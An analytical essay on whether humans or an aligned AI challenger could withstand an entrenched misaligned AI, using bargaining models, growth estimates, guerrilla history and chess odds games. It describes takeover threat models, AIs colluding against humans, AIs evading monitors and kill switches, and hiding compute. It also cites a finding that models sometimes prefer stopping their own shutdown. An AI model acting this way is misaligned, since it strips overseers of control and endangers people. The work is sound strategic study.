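France in 1962 and the United States in 1972 both had factions that wanted peace, and an entrenched AI might contain factions too. But Karnofsky argues that rival AIs would not keep each other in check if they were willing to cooperate against humans, no matter which company or government had built them.

Copies of one system start out identical but may behave differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context in which people deploy a language model changes its preferences about outcomes, including an AI gaining control of 100,000 high-end chips and the model itself stopping an attempt to shut it down. This is a reason to doubt that copies in different jobs would automatically agree. It is weaker evidence about copies that could consult each other and shared an enemy.

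In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs, because systems that think in very different ways might struggle to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people fail to overpower one man with six bullets because nobody can organise a rush. But he thinks AIs could fight without a common government, as rebels do in civil wars.

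Disagreement among AIs would help humans only if some faction gained from ending the war or siding with humans. AI factions might disagree about how to divide resources while agreeing that humans should get none. Competition could also make things worse for humans. In Mohseni's model, AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, which puts generous variants at a disadvantage.

Suppose a variant that cares about people leaves them 10% of its resources, while an uncaring one keeps everything. If monitors catch 30% of the uncaring variants and confiscate half of what they have, the expected penalty is 15%, and the uncaring variants die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the penalty falls to 7.5% and the uncaring variants take over. If the monitors came from the same AI population, the uncaring variants would win once they made up more than a third of it, even if monitors initially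 caught 30% of them. An entrenched AI is misaligned by definition, so uncaring variants would probably exceed a third of the population from the start.

### War as a waste of resources

Goldstein mainly uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two parties want the same resources. They can divide them or fight, in which case the winner takes all that is left. War destroys some of the resources, so some division always leaves both sides better off than fighting would.

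Let h be the weaker side's chance of winning and d the share of resources that war destroys. The weaker side can expect h(1 − d) of the resources from fighting and should refuse any deal that gives it less. The stronger side can expect (1 − h)(1 − d), so it will give up at most 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d). The range of deals that both sides would accept therefore has width d.

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Shares for the weaker side that both prefer to war |
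|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 1% | 20% | 1–21% |
| 1% | 1% | 1–2% |

A side with almost no chance of winning could still get a fifth of everything if the war would be destructive enough. In this model, the stronger side has limited aims because conquest is destructive, not because of its character. As the last row shows, an AI that could win almost without damage would have no reason to offer much, and it might have enough bargaining power to hold the weaker side to the bottom of the range.

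Goldstein analyzes only AIs of roughly human-level power. He sets aside dramatically stronger AIs, which he compares to people stepping on anthills because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. A self-sufficient entrenched AI facing scattered humans may be one of these. His model fits better if the opponent is an aligned challenger with a tenth of the AI's industry and the means to do real damage.

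Even within those limits, Goldstein thinks war between humans and AIs is relatively likely, because bargaining fails when the parties disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

If the weaker side in the second row of the table believes its chance of winning is 40% while the AI puts it at 10%, the weaker side will demand at least 32%, the AI will offer at most 28%, and they will fight. Stalin and the Finns misread each other in 1939, although their countries had a long shared history. People and AIs would have no earlier wars to learn from. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and some weapons that kill people would do nothing to machines. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident because they cannot imagine an AI as anything but a tool.

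Limits on a war are also hard to agree because both sides must recognise them and expect the other to keep to them. In Korea, the United States and China kept the fighting on the peninsula, and each could see where the other had stopped. Schelling thought such limits work best at obvious lines that mean something to both sides, such as a river, a border, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have no civilians of its own whose safety it would exchange for that of ours, and its data centres might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side does best if both hold back, but holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

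Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, partly to create a border that both sides could recognise. A new border was enough for Stalin in 1940, but it is much less clear what border would satisfy an AI.

### Reasons to spare a weaker party

The economist Henry Thompson accepts most of the pessimist's assumptions and still doesn't conclude that humanity is finished. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a far stronger AI that cares nothing for people and wants a resource they produce, such as zinc. It would trade if humans could credibly punish theft. If they could not, they would still have three possible protections:

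- Several AIs might compete. People could move their production to whichever one took least, so each would have to restrain itself.
- A single AI with nobody to compete against would own, in effect, a share of everything humans will ever make. It would do better to tax them than to ruin them, as a settled dictator does better than a roving bandit.
- If the AI had only one chance to steal, people could produce just enough to live on. It would then have to pay in advance for anything more.

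The case for taxing depends on the AI's patience. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each year from taxes, and s what it gets each year after it has ruined its subjects. If δ is the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, taxing is better when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI should tax if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that engineers who give AIs short-term goals to make them safer could encourage plunder. In his account, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and humans who can neither impose sanctions nor leave.

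The tax argument works only if people produce something that the AI could not get with fewer resources without them. In the example, s is low because output collapses once the AI has robbed its subjects. Suppose instead that it could put robots on the same land and mine 60 units a year. Now s is greater than T, and taking everything is better however patient the AI is. A patient AI would even find replacement more attractive, because it would be more willing to wait for the robots to make up for the resources used to build them.

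Thompson discusses the self-sufficient AI only briefly, in his conclusion, where he suggests that humans might bribe it to limit the damage its activities cause them. It is hard to see what humans could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

Some outcomes Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe are also bleak. He accepts that slavery fits his model, although the AI would have an interest in keeping its slaves healthy. Humans taxed by the AI might lose their own government, whereas Finland kept its government in 1940.

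Mohseni's model gives a threshold for when this kind of protection runs out. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need for that. Leverage is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human help, plus the fraction humans could destroy if talks failed. Suppose humans need 10% of resources. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without their help has reason to leave them that much. If better robots cut that loss to 2%, humans must be able to destroy more than 8% of the AI's output to keep their 10%.

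Mohseni adds that being useful is not enough if the AI can make suppliers compete with each other. Groups of workers offering the same labour would undercut each other, whereas a group that controlled an irreplaceable machine could hold out for good terms. Those terms might not extend to anyone outside the group.

One objection is that growth would let an AI support people with a small share of its resources. Mohseni agrees, but replies that an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to give up even that share. The United States was rich enough to feed its horses and mules, but their number fell to less than half its former size once tractors and cars had replaced them. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view, argues that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Whether he is right seems to depend on whether the AI can get what it wants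 without their land, energy or materials, and economic theory alone isn't enough to determine that.

### Why a growing power cannot promise much

Suppose humans have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 5% chance next year, and that war destroys a fifth of all resources. If they fight now, they can expect to end up with 24% of the resources. A permanent deal that gave them 30% would leave both sides better off than war, since the AI would keep 70% instead of an expected 56%. But next year humans could expect just 4% from fighting, so the AI could break the deal and impose far worse terms. Humans who foresee this may fight now, and an AI that expects them to attack may strike first.

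Political scientists call this a commitment problem. There is a deal that both sides would prefer to war, but the rising side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Similarly, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it did not want to bargain later with a nuclear-armed Iraq.

Some concessions are dangerous because they shift power, as giving up Finland's border fortifications in 1939 would have done. Goldstein sees the same problem with any deal over an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself, because whichever side concedes will be weaker in the next negotiation.

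Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their power so that their subjects would invest more. An AI might commit to a fixed tax for the same reason, but it would have this incentive only while it wanted the extra output. Mohseni thinks devices that hold an AI to its promises are most likely to work if people build them while they can still halt its growth. They could no longer do that once the AI was entrenched.

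If an aligned challenger grows more slowly than the entrenched AI, it cannot rely on any promise the entrenched AI makes. If it grows faster, the entrenched AI becomes the declining power and has a motive to attack while it is still ahead. The challenger might avoid this by hiding its growth, but secrecy would make the two sides more likely to disagree about who would win.

### When delay helps the stronger side

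Hanoi gained from delay because American patience shrank while its own supplies kept coming. An entrenched AI's patience might not shrink, and its industry could grow very quickly. If its output doubled every year while the weaker side's stayed flat, a 10:1 ratio in industrial output would become 80:1 after three years. Under Lanchester's square law, if both sides turned the same fraction of their output into forces, each unit on the weaker side would have to be 100 times as effective as an enemy unit to fight evenly at the start, and 6,400 times as effective three years later.

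Yearly doubling is an assumption, and nothing like it has ever happened across a whole economy. It rests on the idea that machines could do every step of making more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists these steps as extracting materials, making parts, assembling robots, building factories and power stations, and producing the chips to train the AIs that control the robots.

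Binder used US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He found that, with that year's production methods, it could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years counting construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and new factories would have no one to staff them.

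Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of what their buildings and equipment are worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one year. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest this method, so their estimate is not fully independent of Binder's. Overall, they judge only that the number of robots would at first double over something like a few years, not months or decades. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

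Both estimates describe peacetime growth. An AI at war would spend part of its output on weapons and lose some of its power stations. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, a 10:1 ratio would become about 35:1 in three years. He also expects the first doubling from today's economy, which has few robots, to take several years, but an entrenched AI might already be past that stage.

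The weaker side's growth matters just as much. If S and W are the doubling times of the stronger and weaker sides in years, the ratio after t years is the starting ratio multiplied by 2^(t/S − t/W). Every case in the table starts from 10:1.

| Stronger side's output | Weaker side's output | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Flat | 20:1 | 80:1 | 320:1 |
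| Doubles every two years | Flat | 14:1 | 28:1 | 57:1 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | 14:1 | 28:1 | 57:1 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year | 10:1 | 10:1 | 10:1 |
| Doubles every two years | Doubles every year | 7:1 | 3.5:1 | 1.8:1 |

Humans without automated industry are probably stuck in one of the first two rows. An aligned challenger could do better, since it could use the same kinds of machines as the entrenched AI. If the challenger doubled its output every year and the entrenched AI doubled its own every two years, the challenger would catch up in less than seven years. It would have to survive that long against an enemy that had every reason to stop it and started with better access to land, energy and ore.

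Stronger sides have gained from long wars before, as Russia did in the Caucasus, but an enemy that grew faster would gain sooner. Finland had 15 months of peace between its two wars with the Soviet Union. In a pause of that length, an enemy whose output doubled every year would increase it to 2.4 times the original level.

Growth also reduces the share of the AI's output that the weaker side can threaten to destroy. If humans can destroy industry that produces 20% of the AI's output today, and that output doubles every year, the same attack would destroy only 2.5% of it after three years. On Mohseni's account, humans' leverage would shrink in proportion, and any deal that depended on it would become harder to keep.

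The same growth would make a small human territory less threatening and less valuable to the AI. An AI with a satiable goal might then leave it alone, as great powers have left many small neighbours alone. An AI with an insatiable goal would still have reason to take the land, and the share of its output needed to do so would fall each year.

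## Would terrain, outside supply or skill help against an entrenched AI?

If an entrenched AI would neither settle nor lose patience, its opponents would have to survive its full strength. Terrain, foreign supply and skill have each let weaker sides do that for a time, but their success always depended on the enemy or on other countries as well. The Finns could ambush Soviet troops on the Raate road because those troops had to use it, and Hanoi's artillery came from foreign factories that American aircraft would not bomb. The conditions for surviving an AI would also depend on who opposed it, since humans need farmland and air, while an aligned AI challenger would need neither but would need a lot of electricity.

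### Terrain and hiding

Forest and snow trapped a Soviet division in a single column in 1940. An AI's forces would probably include few infantry and many aircraft, which can fly over woods that a tank can't enter. Heavy goods would still have to travel by road, rail or sea. Mountains and swamps would therefore slow an AI building mines and factories in a remote area, but would do much less to stop it attacking the people there.

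Hiding from an attacker has also become harder. In Ukraine, cheap drones watch the front almost continuously, and by 2025 both armies found it dangerous to drive within 10 or 15 km of the line. Thermal cameras detect warm bodies at night, and radar satellites can image the ground through cloud. Colonel Siilasvuo gathered 11,500 men in the forest near Suomussalmi without his enemy realising how few they were. A modern army would have far more trouble hiding such a force.

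Small groups can still hide. Russian infantry in Ukraine learned to creep forward in twos and threes, often in fog. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, and Israel had constant aerial surveillance and troops on the ground, but it took a year to find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, and the soldiers who killed him had run into him by chance. Hamas and its allies had taken about 250 hostages, and in two years Israeli forces rescued eight of them alive. Tunnels explain much of this. But Israel also wanted the hostages back alive, which limited the force it could use near them. An AI that wanted nothing from the people in a tunnel would not have that reason to hold back.

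Guerrillas have often hidden among civilians, and Lyall and Wilson argued that mechanised armies lose to guerrillas because these armies can't tell them from civilians. An AI that controlled phones, cameras and payment systems might know a district better than any foot patrol. People could give up their phones and use cash, but then they might stand out.

An AI may not need to tell guerrillas from bystanders. Armies occupy towns because their governments want taxes, labour or loyal subjects, and an AI that still relied on human workers would likewise have to police them. A self-sufficient AI could guard its own sites and ignore everyone else until it wanted their land, or destroy a whole region without sorting the people in it. Hiding would help humans most if the AI needed them, or if it cared so little about them that the last few weren't worth finding.

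ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND researchers found human extinction caused by AI to be possible but extremely difficult. Scattered groups might last a long time in remote places, but they could not work large fields or run factories without being detected by satellite, so they would have little to fight with. These hidden communities would also have no government or economy, whereas Finland survived with its government and most of its economy.

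A challenger would have to hide computers. Karnofsky guessed that one copy of a human-level AI would need 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10¹⁵ a second per kilowatt, including power for cooling, so each copy would need about 100 watts.

| Copies running | Power needed | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 kilowatts | One medium-sized office building |
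| 1 million | 100 megawatts | 80,000 American homes |
| 300 million | 30 gigawatts | Thirty large nuclear reactors |

Almost all of this power turns into heat, and a large site needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from above. The true power use per copy could easily be ten times higher or lower. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so something more efficient than today's chips seems physically possible. On present hardware, though, a challenger could hide enough AI copies to form a research team, but not enough to form a workforce.

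Hiding also conflicts with growing. A challenger that started with a thousand copies and doubled them every year would reach a million in ten years, and would then use as much power as a small city. It could spread its copies across many buildings, but that would make it harder for them to work together. It could run secretly on the entrenched AI's own computers if the entrenched AI kept poor track of them, but relying on that seems risky. A chip factory is much harder to hide than a room of computers, so a challenger in hiding would mostly have to use chips that already existed.

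### Who could be a patron?

If one AI held 95% of the world's industry, the weaker side would have at most the other 5%, and nobody would be left to supply it. It would have to rely on stockpiles and captured equipment. Finnish troops could fire the Soviet guns they captured, but a captured robot might need software that the AI controlled.

A patron could exist in a world with several AIs, or with one dominant AI and some independent states. How long it could keep helping would depend on how fast each side grew. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become larger than all the others combined without a war. His argument applies to any actor with most of the world's industry, including a misaligned AI, though that isn't his subject.

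Once machines can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Davidson thinks growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts with 60% of the world's output and another with 40%. If both grew at the same steady rate, the ratio would stay at 1.5:1. Under Davidson's equation, the smaller economy has grown only 2.5 times by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the ratio is 6:1. A starting ratio of 10:1 would become 91:1 over the same tenfold growth.

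The equation can't hold for long, because it gives infinite output at a finite date. Davidson calls his ideas speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. Still, the equation suggests that a smaller challenger might grow more slowly than the entrenched AI because of its size, even if both used the same technology.

Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. A country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest if the other 75% traded with each other. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away. So independent powers could support a weaker side indefinitely only if they together had at least half of the world's industry and kept trading. If an AI already held more than half, a patron might still help for some years, but the patron would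 keep falling further behind.

A small patron that controls an essential product, such as ASML's lithography machines for making chips, might have more influence than its size suggests. But Davidson points out that a leader with over half of world output could survive a break in trade. If every country's output fell to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left. An economy that doubles its output every year or faster also recovers quickly from even a large loss. An essential supplier could therefore delay an AI but probably not stop it.

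A patron would also need a reason to help. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expects to be shut out in a later round has a reason to oppose the first. Similarly, a state or a rival AI might arm humans to stop the strongest AI from turning on it next. Davidson doubts that this fear would always be enough to prevent a bloc, since its members might share an ideology or find a way to commit to staying together. Rival AIs might also agree to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out.

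If such a patron existed, it would probably get more from helping a challenger than from helping human fighters. A challenger could use chips and electricity directly for research or weapons, and a patron could send it designs and software over a data link. But a patron might fear creating a new rival. China armed North Vietnam for years, then invaded the reunited country in 1979.

### Skill and the evidence from chess

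An AI would probably have more operational skill than its human opponents. Egypt spent six years retraining its army after 1967, whereas an AI that had taught one machine to fight could copy the result to all the others. It could also coordinate them much faster than a human staff could. It might still plan poorly in some respects, particularly when facing something it had never met, but human commanders would have the same problem.

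Strong chess players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their own pieces, and such games offer a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of material. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal described a 2023 experiment with odds games against Stockfish 14, a chess program rated around 3550. Titotal was a casual player with an estimated international rating of about 1100, while a master is at about 2200. In an even game, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish was less than one in a million.

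When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. titotal's plan was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, where a queen is worth nine pawns, titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a ratio of 1.3:1. If each side lost all its bishops and knights, the ratio would rise to 27:18, or 1.5:1. Equal losses favour the larger side, as they do in Lanchester's square law.

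Removing one of Stockfish's rooks helped titotal far less, and titotal needed about 50 games to get one win. A rook starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game, so Stockfish played on nearly equal terms for most of the opening. During that time titotal's extra rook contributed little to the fight, like the tanks at the back of the Soviet column on the Raate road.

Stockfish was not designed to play from a disadvantage. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it gives little weight to setting traps in a lost position. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play strong humans at odds, and these do much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 long games in which Leela played without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost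 5, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one graphics card.

The humans who beat Leela in Jerusalem had to play almost perfectly. Every winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test in fast games, where Leela started without its queen and its opponents without only a knight. It offered $300 to the first strong player to outscore Leela over 30 games.

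| Program and handicap | Material ratio | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish without a rook | 39:34 | titotal, about 1100 | Human won about 2% |
| Stockfish without two bishops | 39:33 | titotal | Two wins each |
| Stockfish without its queen | 39:30 | titotal | Human won about 90% |
| Leela without a rook, long games | 39:34 | 17 players, average 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
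| Leela without a rook, blitz | 39:34 | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Leela, queen for knight, blitz | 36:30 | Masters and grandmasters | One player came out ahead, 20–14 |

Stockfish's results in 2023 therefore understated how much material a machine could give up and still win. The later results still support titotal's main point that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. Grandmasters can beat Leela when it plays without its queen, and nobody expects it to win with only a king and a few pawns.

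The Leela Chess Zero project estimated that strong players, when its engine started without a rook, performed about 600 rating points better in long games than in blitz, where they had less time to think. Humans might likewise do better against an AI in a slow war than in a fast one, but a slow war would also give the AI time to build more factories.

Chess is a poor model of war in other ways, so converting a chess handicap into soldiers or factories would be guesswork. Both players see the whole board, take turns and have to follow the same rules, and neither can have more pieces and pawns than they started with. In a war, each side can hide its forces, invent weapons or persuade the other's allies to change sides. Titotal thought these possibilities favour the more intelligent side, but that the difference in resources could also be far larger than in chess. A player missing a queen is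 outmatched by only 1.3:1 in material, while the wars in Arreguín-Toft's data have a material power ratio of at least 5:1.

Titotal was considering a rogue AI that humans had caught early, when it was smarter than them but they had nearly all the resources. An entrenched AI would have the advantage in both intelligence and resources, like Stockfish playing with an extra queen. The odds games give no reason to think humans could win from that position.

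An aligned challenger could, like Leela, have less material but more skill. But Leela wins its odds games because its human opponents make mistakes. It would nearly always lose to an equally strong program if it started without a rook. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the view that aligned AIs could fight as hard for control as rogue ones, so numbers would decide the outcome. If so, a challenger that was only as skilled as an AI with ten times its industry would probably lose. To win, it would have to be much more skilled or catch the entrenched AI unprepared, as Israel caught Egypt in 1967.

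### Could a technological lead make up for size?

A challenger might also have better weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in a discussion of Davidson's post that a 20-year lead in military technology has been close to decisive over the past century. He thought such a lead might have let a country the size of Israel defeat one the size of the United States, and suggested that anyone who doubts this consider a 40-year lead instead.

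AI could produce such a lead quickly. If AI systems were advancing technology at 100 times the normal speed, someone six months ahead would have a 50-year lead. But at ten times the normal speed, six months would be worth only five years, and a 20-year lead would take two calendar years to build.

Davidson agreed that one country might outgrow the others in this way, but he was less confident that it would. He raised three difficulties:

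- Designs need factories. Even with brilliant AI researchers, it might take longer than six months to build enough robots and power stations, and the other side could use that time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected industry to expand much faster.
- Others can copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a strong model by improving on training methods from American ones, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Kokotajlo replied that humans would still be copying at human speed, so their copies would be out of date when they were finished.
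- The leader may need companies such as ASML, which could ask for a large share of the gains or work with its rivals. Kokotajlo thought that a superhuman AI could buy such a company, hack it or lure away its staff and suppliers.

Past wars give some support to Kokotajlo's claim. Many of the Iraqi tanks that American forces met in 1991 were designs from the 1950s and 1960s, and coalition troops won even when outnumbered. But a side with better weapons has to field them in quantity. Germany was the first country to use jet fighters regularly in combat, in 1944, though it had too few to change the air war. An army 50 years behind might also be able to punish an attacker it couldn't defeat, because a nuclear bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city.

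An entrenched AI would probably have a lead over humans as well as an advantage in size. It is less clear that it would have a lead over a challenger AI. It would have far more computing power for research, but it might be reluctant to use that power to improve itself, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which an AI decides against designing a successor for this reason. If the entrenched AI stopped improving, a later AI could overtake it despite starting with fewer resources. A small country with new technology has outgrown larger ones before. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

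An aligned challenger would face a similar problem, because it would have to make sure that each improved version of itself still shared human aims. Checking this would take time, so an entrenched AI that was careless about its own goals could improve itself faster. The side that first learned to build a successor it could trust would have an advantage that didn't depend on the size of its industry, but nobody knows which side that would be.

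### Responding to a rogue AI before it is entrenched

Humans would have their best chance while they still controlled most industry, and people have begun to plan for that situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. In the first half, an unknown attacker took over vehicles, drones and other machines across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, investigators learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

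Participants spent much of the first half trying to work out who was behind the attack, because they wanted to prepare for war if it was China but would need China's help to contain a rogue AI. In the second half, all four groups considered international cooperation vital and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far.

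The participants wanted several things that the government did not have:

- a way to shut down selected machines and networks without shutting down everything
- experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies
- secure communications and backup systems for services such as food and health care
- a plan written before the crisis

Some of these would serve the same purpose as older advantages. Backup systems that an AI could not reach would be a kind of sanctuary, and Chinese cooperation would be a form of outside help. But we can't tell from the exercise whether they would be enough, because it recorded what a small number of people believed after two hours of discussion, and its designers had decided in advance that the AI would spread.

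*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do on its own if a rogue AI had spread across the world and threatened humanity. It covers three measures that might take effect quickly and globally: damaging electronics over wide areas with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI.

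Vermeer found none of the three options reliable. It is uncertain how much a pulse would damage the AI's equipment, and other nuclear powers might mistake the pulse for an attack on them. The internet would be hard to shut down because it has no single off-switch and was built to keep working when parts fail. A pulse or an internet shutdown would also cripple the power, communications or computing that humans needed to keep fighting. Specialised AI tools are still speculative and might get out of control themselves. He concluded that preventing such a situation matters most, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis.

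He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and efforts to deter or persuade an AI. Those might work better against an AI that depended on a few known sites. AI companies are also building emergency controls into their systems, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

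An entrenched AI would be harder to stop than the AI in either RAND study, because humans would no longer have most of the industry, networks and weapons that these plans rely on.

### The factors compared

There has never been a war of this kind, so the confidence column gives only a rough judgement of how likely each row is to be right.

| Factor | Condition it depends on | Humans | Aligned challenger | Confidence |
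|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain that narrows the fight | The AI has to move heavy forces over land | Slows building more than attack | Little help, because its sites need power and are open to attack from the air | Medium |
| Hiding | The AI can't find the weaker side, or has no reason to look | Small groups might survive but could do little damage | Could hide a small number of copies, but not while growing quickly | Medium for humans, low for a challenger |
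| Outside supply | An independent industrial power is able and willing to help | None if one AI holds nearly everything; possible in a divided world | The same, though a patron might find it more useful, or more threatening | High that a patron is necessary, low on whether one would exist |
| Operational skill | The weaker side is much better, and the gap in resources is not too large | The AI probably has the advantage | Could match the AI, but would need to exceed it by a wide margin | Medium for humans, low for a challenger |
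| Technological lead | A side can turn better designs into enough weapons before the other catches up | The AI probably has the lead | Possible if the entrenched AI is slow to improve itself | Low |
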